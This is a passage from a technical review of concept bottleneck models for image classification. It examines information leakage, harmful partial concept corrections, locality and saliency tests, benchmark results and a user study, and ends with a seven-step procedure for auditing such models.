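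The figure of 4.45 comes from comparing two independent models trained from different random starting points. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01. The hybrid trained with the extra loss also improved more than the independent model when corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that this hybrid is no less interpretable by the field's usual measures.

### Whether those measures could detect the harm

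Concept AUC could not settle whether to remove the extra information, because a concept score can rank examples perfectly and still encode the whole label. Leakage scores would not settle it either. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a concept-task leakage of 0.0017 for their energy-based CBM, far below the other designs. The leakage was low because that model predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concept scores.

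The weight comparison shows that the hybrid ranks its named concepts much as the independent model does, but it is weak evidence of how much the hybrid relies on them. Suppose five named concepts have a weight of 1, the other 17 have a weight of zero, and each of the 500 unnamed units has a weight of 0.2. The five largest weights would all belong to named concepts. But if all inputs were independent and varied equally, the unnamed units would account for 20/25, or 80%, of the variance in the species score.

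A more direct test is to switch the unnamed units off. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the side channel's output with values that don't depend on the image and measure the share of predictions that stay the same, which they call the Sidechannel Independence Score. With 1,000 test images, the score's 95% margin of error is 4.3 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality, not the 2 points they state. If the hybrid did no better than the independent model with its unnamed units switched off, at least 25.7% of its predictions on the photographs would have to change, so the score could be at most 74.3%.

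This test also has a gap, since it covers only the side channel. A soft CBM that encodes the label in its concept scores has no side channel, so it would score 100%.

Improvement under correction also does not by itself show that a model recognises the concepts well. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no concept loss, treating 22 of its units as concepts. Its accuracy rose when true values replaced those units' outputs, because the head had learned to use true values, but the units predicted the concepts with an AUC of only 80.8%.

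### Corrections made one at a time

The extra loss trains the model for the case where a user corrects every concept, but users will normally correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, examine such partial corrections and prove that meeting the two conditions for benign leakage does not prevent harm.

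Their counterexample has a named concept $c$ and an unnamed one $u$, both fair coin tosses. The label is $y=c+3u$, and the extractor gets $c$ wrong 10% of the time. A residual unit outputs 1 when the predicted concept and $u$ differ, and 0 otherwise. The head recovers $u$ from the predicted concept and the residual, so when the extractor gets $c$ wrong, the predicted label is off by 1. If a user corrects $c$, the residual stays the same and the head computes the wrong $u$, so the predicted label is off by 3. Correcting every mistake raises the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.9.

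This model satisfies localization exactly and misses sufficiency by 0.47 bits. If the residual instead outputs $u$ itself, correcting $c$ removes all error, even though the model now misses localization by 0.47 bits and satisfies sufficiency exactly. The two gaps add up to 0.47 bits in both models, so their sum can't distinguish the harmful model from the harmless one. The loss $L_{\text{int}}$ can, because it reaches zero only for the harmless model. Espinosa Zarlenga also conceded that no property of the representations can guarantee useful interventions, since their usefulness depends on the head as well.

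The CUB experiments are the stronger objection. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average label loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Harm was more common when the concept set was less complete.

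An added monotonic loss penalises any increase in label loss when one more predicted concept is replaced with its true value. It changes only the residual and the head, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concept scores. With this loss, the share of replacement orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in label loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

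These increases are small. If the loss is cross-entropy in natural-log units, an increase of 0.0054 means that the typical probability given to the right species falls by about half a percent. But the increases are averages over the test set, and a correction that improves predictions for most birds can still make them much worse for a few.

### Shortcuts and changed images

Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the safety concerns that leaked information may include shortcuts and that leaky models may respond poorly to corrections when the images change. The paper accepts both concerns as legitimate but argues that shortcuts affect all neural networks, not just concept-based models. That is true, but a concept-based model, unlike an ordinary network, comes with a list of concepts, which can suggest that it relies on bone spurs when it really relies on the type of scanner.

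Sufficiency also makes this worse, because $I(Y;X\mid C)$ includes everything in the image that predicts the label in the training data. If each species appears against its own background, that information includes the background, so minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ encourages the model to keep it.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* offers MixCEM as a compromise for changed images. Each concept has two fixed vectors, for "present" and "absent", plus an adjustment computed from the image. The model multiplies the adjustment by $1-H(\hat p)$, where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability. It keeps 92% of the adjustment at a probability of 0.99 and none at 0.5. Concept predictions tend to become less certain on noisy images, so less of the hidden information reaches the head.

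On an incomplete version of CUB, MixCEM and the CEM both classified about 74% of clean photographs correctly. With 5% of pixels corrupted and no corrections from users, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. When users corrected concepts on noisy AwA2 images, with about a tenth of the attributes available, MixCEM was up to 48 points more accurate than the CEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM doesn't always regain its clean-image accuracy. It also relies on uncertainty as a warning sign, and a bird on a misleading background may not make the concepts look uncertain.

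### Whether a partial explanation is enough

An incomplete concept set can fully explain a model's predictions even if it doesn't determine the correct labels. Espinosa Zarlenga confuses the two in arguing that such a set can't fully explain any model's predictions, and that leaky models are therefore no worse in this respect. An independent CBM with only 22 hard concepts will often predict the wrong species, but anyone with the 22 values and the head's weights can reproduce its prediction exactly. The hybrid's prediction also depends on 500 numbers that nobody can interpret.

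How much an incomplete explanation matters depends on who uses it. A radiologist who wants an accurate second opinion, and who sometimes corrects the model when it misses a bone spur, can work with one. An auditor who has to rule out that the model uses the type of scanner needs a complete explanation, because any such cue would be in the missing part.

### A rule for choosing

The builder should first measure how incomplete the concepts are by comparing a flexible head trained on true concepts with an ordinary network trained on the images. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, the standard CBM scored 71.0% with all 112 CUB concepts, while an ordinary network scored 71.2%. With a quarter of the concepts, the CBM scored 56.5% and the ordinary network 71.4%. The comparison needs concept labels made for each image, because labels copied from the class,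 like CUB's, can make an incomplete set look complete.

| Concepts | What the explanations are for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | Any use | Remove the extra information |
| Incomplete, but people can name and label what is missing | Any use | Add the missing concepts and check again |
| Incomplete | Justifying or auditing decisions | Remove it and accept lower accuracy, or use an ordinary network and don't present concepts as its reasons |
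| Incomplete | Letting experts correct an accurate model | Keep it in a separate channel |

In the last case, the named scores should still be as pure as possible. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one unnamed variable to a Minimal CBM to hold what the concepts leave out, though they haven't tested this. Training should then include $L_{\text{int}}$ and the monotonic loss.

The builder can limit the channel by switching it off at random during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that switching it off more often makes a model rely more on its concepts, and that this is less necessary when the concepts are complete. When the channel was switched off 10% of the time, reliance on the concepts fell below the paper's threshold once about 40% of them were missing. Users should also see, next to each explanation, whether the prediction would change with the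 channel switched off. If it would, the listed concepts do not account for the answer. If the model will be used on new kinds of images, the builder should repeat the corrections on those images before relying on the channel.

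## Testing a trained model by changing inputs and concepts

A builder can test a trained CBM by changing the image to see which pixels affect a concept score, or by changing the concept values to see how the label head uses them. In published tests on bird models, covering an unrelated body part changed concept scores almost as much as covering the part named by the concept. Correcting concept values usually raises task accuracy, but it can do so even when the concept extractor is useless. In recent benchmarks, the ranking of models depends on the measure, so no single test is enough.

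### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an output, in this case a concept score. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for CBMs trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird in both joint and independent models. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The models predicted the concepts correctly in these images, so wrong predictions can't explain the maps.

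An extractor that recognises species would produce maps like these. But Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concepts, and later evidence supports them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the positive saliency falls inside the part a concept refers to. For an ordinary CBM on CUB, the share was 22%, 28% or 65%, depending on the saliency method. The Minimal CBM came last of six models with Grad-CAM and tied for first with Input×Gradient. Across pairs of methods, the average correlation between model rankings was only 0.16 on CUB and 0.10 on Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with outlined object parts.

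These shares also need a baseline. A map spread evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the part covers. That share averages about 5% for Pascal-Part, based on the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list, and the six models scored 6% to 7% with Grad-CAM. Either the extractors ignore the parts or the maps fail to show what the extractors use, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

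Saliency maps are still useful for choosing what to test. If the map for "bone spurs" highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, the builder can cover the marker and see whether the concept's score changes.

### Changing pixels inside and outside a concept's region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into three measures. A concept's region is the smallest set of pixels that determines its value. An extractor respects locality if nothing outside that region affects its score for that concept.

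- Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that someone can cause by giving the pixels outside the region any values at all.
- Locality intervention is the largest difference between the score for an image and the score for any other image in the dataset with the same true value of the concept.
- Locality masking compares the change in the score when a black patch covers the concept's own region with the change when the patch covers another concept's region.

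The first test used images of squares and triangles, with the shape at each position chosen independently. Every network predicted all concepts and labels correctly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Weight decay and adversarial training could not bring leakage below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

This does not show that the networks infer one shape from another, because the search for the worst case can use pixel patterns that no real image contains, and neural networks are generally vulnerable to such patterns. Masking gives different results, as the table shows. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls.

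| Data | Model | Change when its own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The seven-layer CBM had the worst possible locality leakage on shapes (1.0), but masking suggests that it mostly uses the correct part of the image. The CEM had lower leakage (0.72) but responded almost equally to both patches. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of their lower leakage, although the masking results favor the CBM.

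On CUB, no model responded very differently to the two patches. In one example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Raman and colleagues suggest that models learn to infer hidden parts because some photographs don't show them. Training on CUB's species-level labels encourages this, since they give a tail colour even when the tail is out of sight.

On CUB, the masks cover an area around the centre of a part, so they can miss some of a wing. A black patch is also unlike anything in the training data, but patches in the average colour gave similar results.

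Locality intervention is a weaker test of the extractor. An extractor that recognised every species and looked up each one's attributes would pass perfectly, because it would give the same score to all images with the same label.

### Predicting a concept from other concepts

An extractor can be accurate on a concept without looking at it if other concepts give it away. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on how accurate. Suppose the extractor already knows some concepts, and $s$ of them provide clues to a further one. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it is present, it gives the right value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

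$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

The predictor checks the clues in a fixed order and follows the first one present. When it follows a clue, it is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. No clue is present with probability $(1-\beta)^s$, and the bound counts all those images as errors.

Suppose there are five clues to crown colour, each present in 40% of photographs and right 95% of the time. An extractor that uses only these clues can have an error of at most $0.05+0.6^5=12.8\%$, or at most 5.6% with ten such clues. It could therefore be 87% accurate on crown colour even if someone had cropped the crown out of every photograph.

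The argument depends on two conditions missing from the theorem. The clues must occur independently, and each must be just as reliable when the earlier ones are absent. If the five clues always occurred together, 60% of photographs would have no clue. If crown colour were a coin toss in those photographs, the error would be at least 30%.

On real data, it is safer to measure directly how well each concept can be predicted from the others, by fitting a model to the true values of the other concepts and recording its accuracy on held-out images. If the concept extractor is no more accurate than this baseline, its accuracy is not evidence that it uses the part of the image the concept describes. With CUB's species-level labels, the baseline is probably almost perfect, because the other 111 attributes nearly identify the species.

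### Reading an intervention curve

An intervention curve plots task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. For each test image, the tester puts the concepts in some order, replaces the first $k$ predictions with true values, recomputes the label, and repeats this for each $k$. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. Once every concept is corrected, the remaining error is the oracle risk. The curve depends on the order of the concepts and, when the head takes logits, on the number used for "yes", so a report should give both.

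Skirzyński and colleagues drew curves of several shapes for their robot task, on which an ordinary network scored 88%. They corrected only the concepts the model was uncertain about.

| Model and source of concept labels | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, true labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Energy-based CBM, true labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
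| CEM, CLIP labels | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| CBM, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

A rising curve, as in the first row, means that the head uses the concepts in roughly the right way and that the extractor's mistakes were lowering accuracy. The curve in the second row falls before it rises, and comparing only its first and last points would hide the fall.

A flat curve can mean that the extractor makes few mistakes, that the head ignores the concepts, or, as with this CEM, that there are few uncertain concepts to correct. To find out whether the head uses the concepts, the tester can insert wrong concept values. If accuracy barely changes, the label depends on something else.

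If accuracy falls as reference labels replace more of the model's concept predictions, the head may have relied on leaked information, the inserted values may differ from those it was trained on, or the reference labels may be wrong. If inserting the model's own rounded predictions lowers accuracy just as much, wrong labels are not the cause.

A rising curve does not prove that the scores are pure, because a worse extractor can produce a steeper curve. In a CBM without a side channel, the last point doesn't depend on the extractor, since true values have replaced all of its outputs. If a head trained on the true attributes in CUB received random numbers instead of the extractor's scores, accuracy would start near 0.5%, the chance level for 200 species, and still end near 100%.

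### A bound on the error after $k$ corrections

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank concepts by how much each adds to what is known about the label. They then train separate heads on the first 8, 16, 32 and so on, so that a user can stop correcting early. Let $\tilde C^{(k)}$ be the concept vector with the first $k$ values corrected and the rest predicted. Their bound on the error rate is

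$$P_e(k)\le\tfrac12\big(H(Y)-I(Y;\tilde C^{(k)})\big)+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2}}.$$

The first term is half the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the concepts. By the Hellman-Raviv inequality, the best possible classifier has at most this error. The second term penalizes giving the head hard, corrected values when it was trained on soft scores. $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence of the corrected vectors from the training vectors, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a probability.

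The first term must be in bits and $\varepsilon$ in nats. Chen and colleagues use nats for both, but then the first inequality fails for a fair coin, where the best possible error is 0.5 and half the entropy is only 0.35 nats.

With 200 equally common species, $H(Y)$ is 7.64 bits. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% without any penalty requires the concepts to contain at least 7.44 bits of information about the species. A divergence of 0.01 nats adds 7 percentage points to the bound.

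The penalty is also too small, because a head that is optimal for its training scores may not be optimal for corrected values. Allowing for this doubles the second term. For a head trained on continuous scores, $\varepsilon$ is infinite, because those scores have zero probability of exactly equalling the value that a correction inserts. The bound is therefore informative only when the head was trained on hard concepts.

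Chen and colleagues conclude that each correction tightens the bound, so a user can safely stop at any point. This doesn't follow if the scores leak. In the coin-toss example, one score encodes the whole label, and correcting the concept reduces the information about the label from 1 bit to 0 and raises the error from 0 to 50%.

Their experiments show that mixing hard and soft values lowers accuracy. With 16 corrected concepts on CUB, a head trained on only those 16 was 88.7% accurate, while the full head, which received the same 16 corrections and 96 predicted scores, was 83.0% accurate. With 32 corrections, the accuracies were 98.5% and 91.9%, respectively.

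Their result on CelebA is less informative. Accuracy became almost perfect after three corrections, but the task was to predict "attractive", which is also the first concept in their ranked list, so the first correction supplied the answer.

### A benchmark with known true concepts

*Measuring What Matters* uses two tasks. The robot task has 7,680 possible robots. The other task is to check Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct.

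The robot task shows that a CBM with an incomplete concept list can be less accurate than an ordinary network, even after corrections. When the list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, a fully corrected CBM correctly classified 92% of robots with listed foot shapes but only 77% of robots with unlisted ones. Its overall accuracy was about 2 percentage points below the ordinary network's.

The gain from correcting concepts also depends on which ones the corrector gets right. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of concept questions correctly. Across the true and incomplete concept lists together, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved 11%. With the true list alone, the language model's corrections slightly lowered the CBM's accuracy. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether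 the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

On Sudoku, the models could decline to answer but had to be right on 99% of the boards they did answer. The CBM answered 80% of boards and the ordinary network 3%. At lower image resolution, each concept detector lost only a few points of accuracy, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The CBM then answered only 59% of boards.

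Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmark for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and the ranking depends on the concept labels. After all corrections, the standard CBM was the most accurate of four designs with true labels and the least accurate with labels from CLIP.

### A benchmark with several scores for each model

CBM-Bench compares six CBMs trained with concept labels on CUB, Pascal-Part and PartImageNet, another set of photographs with outlined parts. Three of the models pass hard concepts to the label predictor: an autoregressive CBM, which predicts each concept using the earlier ones, and two versions of the stochastic CBM.

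The table shows some results on CUB. The second and third columns come from the edited bird pictures of Bader and colleagues. For the last column, Alshami and colleagues removed concepts from the head's input, most important first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A low value means predictions depend on a few concepts.

| Model | Task accuracy | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported | Saliency inside the part (Grad-CAM) | Area under deletion curve |
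|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 70% | 28.3% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| CEM | 73% | 32.6% | 52.3% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Minimal CBM | 74% | 32.9% | 58.9% | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 72% | 33.9% | 50.2% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Stochastic CBM, covariance per image | 73% | 33.9% | 52.1% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic CBM, shared covariance | 73% | 30.7% | 51.1% | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The CEM is best on saliency and by far the worst on deletion. The ordinary CBM is the worst at detecting a new attribute and the best at no longer predicting the old one. A model that always predicted "absent" would score 0% on the first of these two measures and 100% on the second, so they have to be read together.

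The benchmark also introduces a purity score. For true concept $i$ and predicted concept $j$, it computes an agreement

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+H(c_i\mid\hat c_j)+H(\hat c_j\mid c_i)}.$$

Purity is each true concept's highest agreement with any unit minus its second highest, averaged over concepts. Its maximum depends on the data. With entropies in bits, a perfect extractor scores 0.67 if the concepts are independent and each is present in half of the images, but 0 if every concept has another that always agrees with it. A fair test therefore compares a model's purity with that of the true concepts themselves. Swapping the names of two units doesn't change the score, so high purity doesn't show that the names are right.

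Hard CBMs had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets and almost no concept-task leakage. Preventing leakage can lower task accuracy, however. On PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, a head trained on the true concepts is only about 12% accurate. Hard CBMs had a task accuracy of 9% to 10% and soft ones 71% to 75%, although all had a concept accuracy of at least 98%. About 60 points of the soft models' task accuracy must therefore come from information that the true concepts don't contain.

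Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, saliency and purity into an "intervention risk". However, the formula doesn't include the result of any intervention, and its value depends on the choice of saliency method. They say the benchmark doesn't provide a single ranking and advise choosing measures to suit the application.

Different measures also give conflicting rankings of CBMs that discover their own concepts. Two models ranked among the worst on one measure of whether a concept has a single meaning, and among the best on another. The second measure, which groups similar image regions, correlated better with human ratings (0.51 against 0.18).

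### Whether concepts help people decide

All these tests simulate the user, but Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied 705 real users in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow in photographs where all six concepts were visible. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. Each participant classified ten items, of which the CBM got eight right.

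| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, every kind of support helped, but the three kinds did not differ significantly. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, and their lead over the label-only group was not significant. The model alone would have scored 80%, so the best groups beat it by only 3 points.

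About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow study, the rest were 86% accurate, significantly above the 79% with labels only. Those who changed concepts may have been more careful to begin with, though there was no such difference with emails.

Real users also correct fewer concepts than an intervention curve assumes. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. Redrawing a curve with rates like these would estimate the benefit more realistically. The study did not systematically vary how accurate the concepts were, so it does not show how much wrong concepts would mislead people.

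### An audit in seven steps

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 need only the trained model and held-out images with concept and task labels. Step 3 requires retraining the model, step 5 needs the locations of parts, and step 7 needs new images.

1. Measure held-out accuracy separately for each concept. A concept fails if it does no better than always giving the more common answer. If it does no better than a prediction from the other concepts' true values, its accuracy says nothing about whether the extractor looks at the right part. Even a concept that beats both baselines may depend on the background or on some other cue that nobody labelled.

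2. Pass the rounded predictions to an oracle label head. If the model's own head is accurate and the oracle head is not, the concepts are wrong in a way that the model's head has learned to undo, as happened on Elements. A pass doesn't cover concepts that the task hardly uses, and an extractor that recognises species would pass on CUB.

3. Retrain the model with one concept at a time and compare it with a predictor that uses the true value of that concept. A model that predicts the label clearly better than this has extra information in its score. Since this step trains new models, it tests the training method more than the finished model, and it can't detect information spread over several scores.

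4. Compute leakage scores on everything the head receives, including vectors and side channels. Values well above those for a hard version of the same model are a failure. Low values don't show that the scores mean what their names say, because the reference labels may themselves be proxies.

5. Cover the part that a concept names, then cover an unrelated part of similar size. The model fails if the score changes about equally in both cases. Leakage scores are no substitute for this step. Raman and colleagues found that two earlier impurity scores could not distinguish models with high and low locality leakage. A pass shows that the score depends on the crown, for example, but not whether it depends on the crown's colour or its shape.

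6. Draw intervention curves for several random orders, using true values, the model's own rounded answers and deliberately wrong values. It is a failure if accuracy drops with true values at any point, or barely changes with wrong ones. A pass means that the head uses concepts sensibly, and says little about the extractor.

7. Test images in which concepts that usually occur together are separated, such as Blue Jays with yellow crowns. The model fails if it keeps reporting the usual attribute or misses the new one. Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each pair of species and attribute, kept the 50 in which another model was most confident of the change, and had people check samples. Real photographs of unusual birds are better if the builder can find enough of them, because generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways. This is the most direct test of semantics,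 but a pass covers only the combinations tested.
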